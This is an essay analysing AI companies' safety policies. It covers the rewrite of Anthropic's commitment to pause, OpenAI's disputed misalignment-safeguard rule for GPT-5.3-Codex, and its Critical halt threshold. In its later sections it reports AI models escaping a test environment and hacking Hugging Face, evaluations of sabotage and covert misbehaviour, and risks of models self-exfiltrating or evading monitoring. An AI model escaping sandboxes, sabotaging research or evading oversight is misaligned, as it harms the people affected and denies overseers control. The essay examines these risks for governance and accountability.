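The words "commit to pause" are clear enough, but it is unclear what a commitment means in a document that its author can amend. On a binding reading, Anthropic would pause when the trigger came and would not rewrite the trigger to avoid pausing. On a revisable reading, it would pause only if the policy was still in force when the trigger came. Because these are distinct meanings, the promise was ambiguous and not merely vague. Anthropic would act the same way under both readings until a pause was about to become expensive, which is why the ambiguity could last for more than two years.

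Outsiders therefore relied heavily on what employees told them. The evidence of what employees said varies in quality, and the best is a public written exchange. Soon after the first version appeared, a commenter on LessWrong complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, replied that the commenter could not have read the policy, and quoted its sentence about pausing. He added that Anthropic had committed to setting the conditions for halting after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.1 dropped that commitment. Hubinger has since said that people have taken his words out of context, and that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. This is a possible defence, since the complaint was about clarity, but few people reading the exchange in 2023 would have guessed that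 the distinction mattered.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him privately, on more than a dozen occasions, that the RSP tied the company to the mast and that he should hold it to account. He says they often contrasted it with an earlier, vaguer assurance that Anthropic would not push forward the state of the art. Nobody can check these conversations, and Habryka has long been critical of the company. However, he remembers Karnofsky, who rewrote the policy, as clear and consistent, and he would have little reason to exempt him if he were inventing a grievance.

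Karnofsky cannot recall hearing staff make such promises, and he is surprised that people have offered so few specifics about who promised what and who made plans because of it. He also says he would never have agreed in 2023 that later versions would change only in the details. His earlier writing partly supports his account. In a report on if-then commitments, he suggested that companies include escape clauses for when a rival that ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models. But that report described commitments in general, and a reader of the RSP had no reason to look there for the meaning of Anthropic's promise.

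Another employee, Drake Thomas, gave the most telling account, because he was criticizing his own side. He wrote that much of the first version, along with what many staff said about it in 2023 and 2024, presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than made sense. He counts himself among those who acted poorly. He also denied that a secret internal version with clearer rules ever existed, and said that no version explained exactly what a "commitment" was or what breaking one would mean. He wrote that the early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through".

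Thomas also said he knew of discussions, open to staff, about something like version 3 as early as January 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2, which opened with a line about a public commitment. The discussions were not yet a decision, and the board approved version 3 only shortly before its release. Still, a well-informed employee in May 2025 would have put less weight on the opening line than a regulator would have.

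### Agreeing on words without agreeing on meaning

Eric Eisenberg offered a theory for this in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984). He argued that a deliberately unclear message often serves people at work better than a clear one, because they want to inform each other but also to stay on good terms and keep their options open. This contradicted the common assumption that organisations work best when everyone speaks as clearly as possible.

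The main benefit he saw is that colleagues who would quarrel over a detailed plan can all support a general statement, which each interprets in their own way. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. Thomas says he was fairly open about thinking a unilateral pause was unlikely, while Hubinger reportedly saw a substantial chance that the RSP would one day force one, yet both could defend the policy. Outside the company, some people who feared AI also accepted that Anthropic could keep building it as long as it had promised to stop when its safeguards fell behind.

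Unclear wording also lets an organisation change course while presenting the new course as a continuation of the old. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Anthropic said it had always planned the RSP as a living document. The theory fits only in part here, because the pause sentence itself was firm. Anthropic could change course because it had the power to amend the policy and had left the higher safety levels largely undefined.

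Eisenberg also thought that ambiguity protects a speaker's standing. When a message leaves gaps, listeners fill them with what they already believe about the speaker, so someone with a good reputation keeps it. People who trusted Anthropic took the promise as binding, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known critics of AI companies, wrote after the rewrite that he had never had any confidence in the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role, though a smaller one than the talk about not pushing the frontier.

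The last function is deniability, the speaker's ability to say afterwards that listeners had misunderstood. Hubinger and Karnofsky both answered their critics in roughly this way, but Anthropic largely did not. Its new policy describes its approach as "a change from our previous RSP" and explains the reasons for the change, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use the old wording as an excuse.

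All four functions appear here to some degree, but that doesn't show that anyone intended them. Thomas's description of slow drafts and unwritten understandings suggests that the authors never settled what they meant.

Later researchers have been warier of the theory than Eisenberg was, and some of their objections don't depend on proving a motive. In a 1997 study of the tobacco industry's use of scientific uncertainty, Robert Ulmer and Timothy Sellnow argued that ambiguity is unethical when it deprives people of what they need to make a choice. By that test, someone deciding in 2024 whether to work at Anthropic needed to know whether the company might withdraw its promise once keeping it became difficult. The policy's text showed that it could, but some employees were describing the promise as if it couldn't. Jean-Louis Denis and colleagues raised a different worry in *Escalating Indecision*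 (2011), which follows a Canadian hospital project that dragged on for years, partly because language that everyone could accept let people put off the hard choices. Similarly, Anthropic left its higher safety levels open in 2023, hoping to define them later, and by 2026 had concluded that listing controls in advance was too rigid.

### Why Anthropic says it changed the policy

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave in the post announcing version 3.0 is that it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The company calls this situation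 a "zone of ambiguity". It says it took the cautious option and added the safeguards anyway, but that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic also argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If it stopped while companies with weak protections went ahead, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Some of the safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

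According to Williams and Freund's summary, Karnofsky argues that the old policy's hard triggers gave staff a reason to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would bring burdensome safeguards or even a pause.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Suppose stricter measures prevent 10 units of harm if a model has crossed a threshold, and none if it hasn't. The company should declare a crossing when 10 times the probability of one is greater than the burden of declaring it, measured in the same units. If a declaration brings only extra monitoring, with a burden of 2, the company should make it at any probability above 20 percent. If it brings a pause, with a burden of 8, the probability must be above 80 percent. Evaluators who put the probability at 50 percent would report a crossing if it led to monitoring but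 not if it led to a pause, on the same evidence.

An announcement two weeks before the rewrite fits this worry. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of being able to do a junior AI researcher's work, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgements than it would like. Honest evaluators could have reached that finding, but so could evaluators swayed by the consequences of the opposite one.

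The incentive Karnofsky describes exists because the company decides whether its own triggers have been met. One remedy is to soften the triggers, as Anthropic did. Another is to leave the decision to people who don't bear its consequences, but version 3.0 requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still effectively evaluates itself.

### Is flexible wording more honest?

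All of these reasons rest on a more general argument, that a company should not write as though it knows what it will face when it doesn't. Anthropic had some experience of this. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the RSP, it reported several places where it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, which it blamed partly on an unclear definition of the interval. It had replaced placeholder tests without updating the policy, though on one reading the policy required an update. It had also not designed some tests to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned, because its methods could not produce such a figure with any confidence.

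These lapses were small, and the precise rules had caused some of them. The three-month deadline had pushed teams to test frequently when they needed time to improve their methods, so Anthropic extended it to six months. It is hard to see how this made anyone less safe. An author who puts an exact number on something nobody can yet measure claims knowledge they don't have, and a vaguer sentence may be more truthful.

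This argument justifies vague thresholds, since it is uncertain which tests will matter in three years, but it doesn't justify leaving readers unsure whether the company will rewrite a threshold that gets in its way. Anthropic could have said in 2023 that it intended to pause under certain conditions, that it might drop this intention if rivals didn't follow, and that nobody should rely on it. That would have been clear and flexible, though it would have impressed people much less.

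A company can be precise about its procedures even when it can't specify the danger precisely. It can say who decides and by what date, what it will publish, and who may object. Much of what Anthropic kept in version 3 is procedural detail of this kind.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The case that it did starts with the plain wording and with the people who relied on it, some of whom say they made career decisions because of the RSP. It also takes the escape clause into account. That clause applied when another developer was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic itself wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, of pausing while others raced ahead unprotected, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic instead used its general power to amend the policy, which had no conditions attached, rather than the exit it had described to the public.

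Habryka thinks this makes the promise empty. If the company can change the policy whenever its leaders stop agreeing with it, then whether it pauses depends on whether they want to, and the published triggers only describe their current thinking. Another LessWrong user, aysja, accepts that everyone expected revisions, but expected them to adjust the safeguards, not remove the if-then structure that had made the policy worth having.

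The defence is that the conditions for a pause never arose. There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained or released a model when the policy required it to stop, and it announced the change before it reached the higher levels. Even the harshest critics mostly grant that announcing the change was better than quietly ignoring the rule later. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people who break promises should be held accountable. Williams and Freund reach a milder conclusion. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an open admission to a promise that the company won't keep or will escape by arguing that its contribution to the risk is small.

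In contract law, a party who announces before the due date that it won't perform has usually broken the contract already. Whether the analogy holds depends on how one reads the RSP. If the policy was revisable, Anthropic used a right that was part of the deal, but if it was binding, the rewrite was itself the breach, because the promise was worth something only if the company would not rewrite it. The text alone slightly favours the revisable reading. What employees said, on Thomas's own admission, favoured the binding one, and the company benefited from those statements without correcting them. The complaint is therefore stronger against the way Anthropic let people understand the policy than against its wording. Some outsiders now give the company's promises less weight, which harms it, though the harm is hard to measure.

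The two sides also have not agreed on vocabulary. When Thomas described a duty in version 3 as something Anthropic was "committed" to, Habryka objected to the word. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", which expresses the revisable reading, but Habryka would accept only "intending".

### What the current policy still requires

Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does bind the company to a number of things. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework deals with its legal duties. The main obligations under the RSP are these:

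| What Anthropic must do | When | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3 | Always | Partly, by testing the public models |
| Publish a Risk Report on its models and say whether the benefits justify the risks | Every three to six months | Yes |
| Keep a public Roadmap of safety goals and report on progress | Always, though the goals don't bind | Yes |
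| Have outsiders review the Risk Report and publish their comments | When it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information | Yes, if Anthropic admits that the conditions apply |
| Get approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | When the argument for going ahead rests largely on rivals being risky too | Only through insiders |
| Commission an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures | About once a year | Only if someone publishes the result |
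| Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon | Hardly |
| Delay until its safeguards match or exceed its rivals' | When it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments | Hardly |

Anthropic must also show the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, let staff report breaches anonymously, and not use contracts that stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These duties matter for the table entries that only insiders can verify. The board can still change any part of the policy after consulting the Trust, but Anthropic must publish the new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

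The policy still requires Anthropic to delay if it is far ahead of every competitor, or if every competitor at the frontier is demonstrably careful. The likely case is that several companies are close together and some are less careful than others, and then the policy requires no delay. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic would seldom have "clear evidence" of a safe lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition for delay applies.

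Anthropic has carried out the duties that are easy to check. It published a Risk Report in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. It has also done well on its non-binding goals. In April it reported that it had launched its planned security research projects. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months ahead of the target date. Anthropic chose these goals and assessed its own progress, but the results lend some support to its view that a public target can push a company to act without binding it.

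### Crossing a threshold under the new rules

The softer policy had its first serious test in November 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats this threshold as crossed if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. The policy gives an example in which the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the normal rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

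On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction.

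The earlier evidence had been very close to the threshold. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which reviewed the unredacted text of that part of the report, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. A rule that required a pause at 2.00 and nothing at 1.97 would have made the decision depend on a rounding error, much as Anthropic had argued in February.

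The declaration also partly supports Karnofsky's prediction. Once a crossing no longer threatened to halt the company, Anthropic was willing to announce one based on a forecast. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and METR reported that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from passing on the forecasts for future models.

The consequences are much milder than they might have been. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 adopted Anthropic's earlier working definition of its highest threshold on AI research. Anthropic has since adjusted the definition, so nobody can be sure that the old threshold would also have been met. If it had been, the company would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop. Version 3.4 instead lists plans, each introduced with "We will", including ambitious security research, logging all critical development work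 so that AI can search it for signs of trouble, and systematic checks on how Anthropic's models behave.

The verb is misleading here. According to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and most of these plans come from the Roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments. A ranking based only on verbs, like Zhu's, would place this passage among the strongest in the policy.

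Twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced the six-week training delay. Version 3.4 did not require it, and he presented it as a voluntary step towards the legislation he was proposing. The delay may have been the kind of pause that Anthropic says it would "strongly consider", or it may have had little to do with the threshold. An outsider cannot tell which, because the policy no longer connects pauses to the threshold.

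## OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause before the promise applied, whereas OpenAI left one of its own promises unchanged until it apparently did apply, and then said it had meant something narrower. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and works through long programming tasks. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's safety framework, that rating appeared to require protection against the model itself misbehaving inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring fell short of that standard, but said that the framework was ambiguous and that the requirement did not apply.

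### What the framework requires

The disputed rule is in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework's main table has a row for each threshold and columns for the risk and the safeguards.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI lists two dangers in the risk column. One is that attackers could launch many more attacks than they do now. The other is that a model that could get past OpenAI's monitoring or its sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, leave the company unable to track and limit every other risk.

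The safeguards column requires four things of OpenAI: secure the model to its High standard, protect against misuse when it releases the model externally, protect against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and help improve cyberdefence. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The misalignment item does not mention autonomy.

The row therefore has two possible readings. On the unconditional reading, OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards for every High cyber model that it uses widely in-house. On the conditional reading, it needs them only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

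OpenAI also put long-range autonomy in a separate table of "research categories", abilities that it thought needed more study before it could measure them rigorously. It defined this ability as carrying out, without human direction, a long enough sequence of actions to cause a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack. The response listed in the table is to require a misalignment "safeguards report" if the model is also High or Critical in any of the three main areas. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, uses such reports to judge whether the protections are good enough.

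The other passage is an appendix that lists five kinds of argument that can meet the misalignment standard, alone or together. OpenAI can argue that the model is unable to act autonomously, that it reliably applies human values, that it follows instructions, that oversight catches harmful actions in time, or that the system denies it the means to do harm. For the first, OpenAI suggests a set of long-range autonomy tests as evidence.

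### What OpenAI disclosed at the release

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule that out and treated it as High as a precaution. In one test, which involved breaking through simulated computer networks, the model solved 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor.

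OpenAI then considered the risks of using the model internally. A model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might copy itself out of the company's control or sabotage its research. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had either the inclination or the autonomy to do this. But it admitted that its internal monitoring reviewed what models had done only after the fact, which was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks. It also admitted that it had no robust tests or set threshold for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a collection of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer.

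In a disputed note at the end of that passage, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed these safeguards. It said its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

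The rest of the card gives mixed evidence about the model's autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the problems in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehaviour but near-perfect scores on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested mainly on what the model was unable to do, and Apollo warned that gains in capability like these may weaken safety arguments of that kind.

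### The complaint and the reply

The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks whether AI companies follow their safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides five days after the release in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

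OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy on the substitute tests. The spokesperson added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Several outside readers disagreed that the text was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan, and that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. She was writing for the Midas Project, so this is one side's summary of its allies' views. She also notes that no independent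 body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

Evidence from before the dispute favours OpenAI on this point. In April 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, a persistent critic of the company, reviewed the new framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that "it's not clear" and that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. He found both readings in the text ten months before the dispute, and since he thought OpenAI untrustworthy, he had no reason to invent an excuse for it.

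### Reading the clause by ordinary rules

One reading of an ambiguous text can still be better than the other. Lawyers have standard rules for choosing between readings, and California's Civil Code sets out several for contracts. A safety framework is not a contract, since nobody negotiated it with OpenAI, but most of these rules describe what any careful reader does.

Interpretation starts with the ordinary meaning of the words. The misalignment item makes large-scale internal deployment a condition, but not autonomy. Anyone who read only this item would adopt the unconditional reading. The column heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", slightly weakens the case for that reading, because a guideline is less binding than a requirement and "risk-specific" ties each safeguard to a danger in the neighbouring column.

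That tie matters more when one reads the document as a whole. The only danger in the row that could come from the model itself depends on long-range autonomy. OpenAI also chooses safeguards by first identifying how a risk could arise in a particular deployment, then matching a safeguard to each route. Its best argument is that if a model cannot act alone for long, the risk cannot arise by that route, so no safeguard is needed there.

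But lawyers also prefer a reading that gives every part of a text an effect, and this counts against the conditional reading. Under the research table, a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any main area already needs a misalignment report. If the cyber item applied only to models with that autonomy, it would add little. The appendix is harder to reconcile with the conditional reading, because OpenAI listed lack of autonomy there as one way to meet the misalignment standard, which is odd if the standard never applies to a model that lacks it. OpenAI could reply that policy documents often repeat themselves, that the research table lists only a "potential response", and that it described the appendix as illustrative.

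The rule's purpose supports the same reading as the appendix. The unconditional reading would not force OpenAI to build costly protections around a harmless model, because OpenAI could meet the standard by testing the model's autonomy and recording the result. The main difference is that the unconditional reading requires OpenAI to show that a model lacks autonomy before using it widely, while the conditional reading requires nothing until something shows that the model has it. Since OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy, this difference decided the outcome.

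OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. If it had done the same for autonomy, the safeguards would have been required under either reading of the rule.

If doubt remains after all this, lawyers apply a last rule, *contra proferentem*, and read the unclear term against the party that drafted it, because only that party could have prevented the doubt. Courts use the rule most often against insurers and other companies that write standard contracts. The reasoning suits a safety framework well, since the public had no say in its wording. OpenAI could reply that courts hesitate to penalise anyone under a rule that gave no fair warning, but that protection makes less sense for OpenAI, which wrote its own rule, than for people who must obey rules written by others.

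So OpenAI was probably right that its text was ambiguous, and its critics probably overstated how clear it was, but the critics' reading is still the better one.

### What California law adds

This became a legal question in January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. Before then, it would have been an argument about a company's reputation. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law applies to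 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it openly when necessary. A company that materially changes its plan must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which gives companies a reason to describe a change as a clarification. OpenAI had no such duty if its note only explained the existing rule. But if the note narrowed the rule, and the Preparedness Framework was the document the law covered, OpenAI had until early March to publish a modified framework.

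The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but this exemption does not extend to the duty to comply. If OpenAI sincerely misread its own rule, the exemption might protect its public claim to be in compliance, but not any failure to apply the safeguards.

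Under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the fine depends on severity and is at most $1 million per violation, but the law does not define how to count violations. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. Courts must interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps a prosecutor in a close case. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Gallagher doubts that the lower figure deters a company that investors value at $730 billion.

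A court would also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was the document the law covered in February. The Midas Project assumed that it was, and OpenAI's reported reply addressed the document's meaning, not its legal status. The framework doesn't match the law exactly, though, because OpenAI defines the severe harm it guards against as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the legal thresholds.

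In May OpenAI removed the doubt for later models with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under the California law. The document adopts the law's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. It keeps the definition of High cyber capability almost word for word, as the second of three tiers, but replaces the misalignment item with a general promise to apply "appropriate safety mitigations". In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The disputed clause may therefore no longer carry legal weight, however one reads it.

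### What the Attorney General has done

When Nolan asked about the complaint in February, the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That month, Bonta said he was expanding the office's expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

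He acted publicly against OpenAI only after July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He opened a formal investigation into the incident in August, and his office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

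Bonta's office has presented these steps as a response to the cybersecurity incidents, not to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The February question has so far had no official answer. The two issues are related, however, because the Midas Project's complaint was about missing safeguards on internal models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law in 2025, asked the state in August to strengthen it. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this could also help the company by hindering its competitors.

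### Careless drafting or deliberate ambiguity

None of this shows why OpenAI worded the clause as it did. Four tests can help a reader judge whether an author left a text ambiguous on purpose, though some should count more than others.

OpenAI could have worded this clause precisely. It attached conditions to other items in the same column, such as limiting the misuse safeguards to external deployment, and it wrote an explicit "if" clause in the research table. A short phrase such as "for models with Long-range Autonomy" would have settled the matter. In April 2025, OpenAI advertised the thresholds as "clear" and tied to "specific operational commitments". The clause needed only a yes or a no, whereas "sufficiently minimize" would need a number. But a careless author could almost always have found better wording too, so the availability of precise wording mainly rules out the excuse that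 the subject was too uncertain to be specific about.

OpenAI gained twice from the clause's ambiguity. In 2025 the clause made the framework look stricter, and Stein-Perlman praised the attention to misalignment inside the company as a clear improvement on the old version. In 2026 the narrower reading let OpenAI use the model without safeguards it did not yet have. Strategic ambiguity would produce this pattern, but accidental ambiguity could too, because whoever wrote a text usually gets to announce what it meant and tends to choose the convenient meaning.

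OpenAI published the clarification on the day of the release that first triggered the clause. An explanation published before OpenAI had the model's test results would have been more credible, because the company would not yet have known which reading it needed. But staff also had their first occasion to apply the rule and notice the problem when OpenAI had its first High cyber model. OpenAI disclosed the problem before the Midas Project complained, which counts somewhat against an intention to deceive. SB 53 gave it a reason to disclose something, though, since a developer must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework for each new model.

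Whether the author corrected the text is the best test for telling the explanations apart. Someone who made a mistake can fix it without losing anything, but someone who benefits from the ambiguity has a reason to wait. OpenAI did not state the rule in either form in its May document. In August it was still preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was rewriting much else at the time, which may explain the delay. What a correction changes also matters. Adding the missing condition would only reduce OpenAI's duties, but adding a test and a threshold for autonomy would give outsiders a standard to hold it to.

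Suppose, for illustration, that careless authors fix an ambiguity within six months 60 percent of the time, and authors who wanted the ambiguity do so 20 percent of the time. An ambiguity is then twice as likely to remain unfixed if its author wanted it (80 percent against 40). Suppose also that precise wording is available to 90 percent of careless authors and to every deliberate one. Its availability multiplies the odds that the ambiguity was deliberate by only 1.1. A reader who began by thinking this 50 percent likely would end at about 69 percent, which justifies suspicion but not an accusation.

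The evidence fits a mixed explanation better than either simple one. OpenAI probably drafted the clause carelessly in 2025, since it could have kept its options open by adding a hedge or leaving the item out. When the clause became inconvenient, the company adopted the reading that suited it. Drafts and messages from April 2025 could show whether anyone discussed the autonomy condition, and an Attorney General with subpoena power could ask for them.

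In July OpenAI described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. After the Hugging Face hack, Johnston pointed out that the model involved "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked, "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may...*, 2026).

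Under both readings, a High cyber model with that much autonomy must have misalignment safeguards once OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale. OpenAI described its use of the long-running model as "limited", and the framework does not define "large-scale".

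## OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold: what backing down costs

OpenAI's framework has a threshold above High, called Critical, at which the company promised to stop development. This is a much bigger promise than the disputed safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that a new model, Astra, might have reached Critical. It paused part of the work, then released the model on 3 September. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends largely on how one verb is read. How much reason it had to keep the promise depends on what companies lose when they back down.

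### The promise and its verb

The main table of OpenAI's framework gives one instruction for a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". This counts as a commitment because it names an action without hedging. The entries for biology and AI self-improvement have almost the same wording.

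A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

The phrase "have specified safeguards" can be read in two ways. If "specified" is a verb, OpenAI only has to write down what the safeguards must be, as an architect specifies a sprinkler system before anyone installs it. OpenAI may then resume development as soon as it finishes a document, and it never has to stop if it writes the document early enough. If "specified" describes the safeguards, OpenAI must actually have them. The second reading is harder to apply to the cybersecurity entry, which adds the word "standards", because standards are usually written documents.

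OpenAI partly closes the gap elsewhere in the framework, where it requires safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI can end the halt by writing a document, but it can't meet this requirement that way. The requirement is therefore more demanding than the halt, but it is less precise, because "sufficiently minimize" is vague, and it lets development continue with the safeguards in place.

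OpenAI's framework doesn't define what must halt. "Further development" could mean only training the model that crossed the threshold, or it could also include testing that model and building its successors. OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

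Journalists described a stronger promise than this. Nolan wrote in July that OpenAI had pledged to pause until it could work out better control systems. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards in place. Both are fair summaries of the framework as a whole, but a reader of either would not learn that the halt might last only until the drafting is done.

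### From the Hugging Face incident to the release

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI says it immediately paused any use of frontier models in its research clusters that let them run code or reach the internet, then resumed the work in stages.

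By 25 July several experts had told Nolan that the models seemed to have crossed the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading "would say yes". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston also saw that OpenAI could dispute it, because the definition mentions flaws of all severity levels and the models might not have exploited the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer the question and said it was conducting a review.

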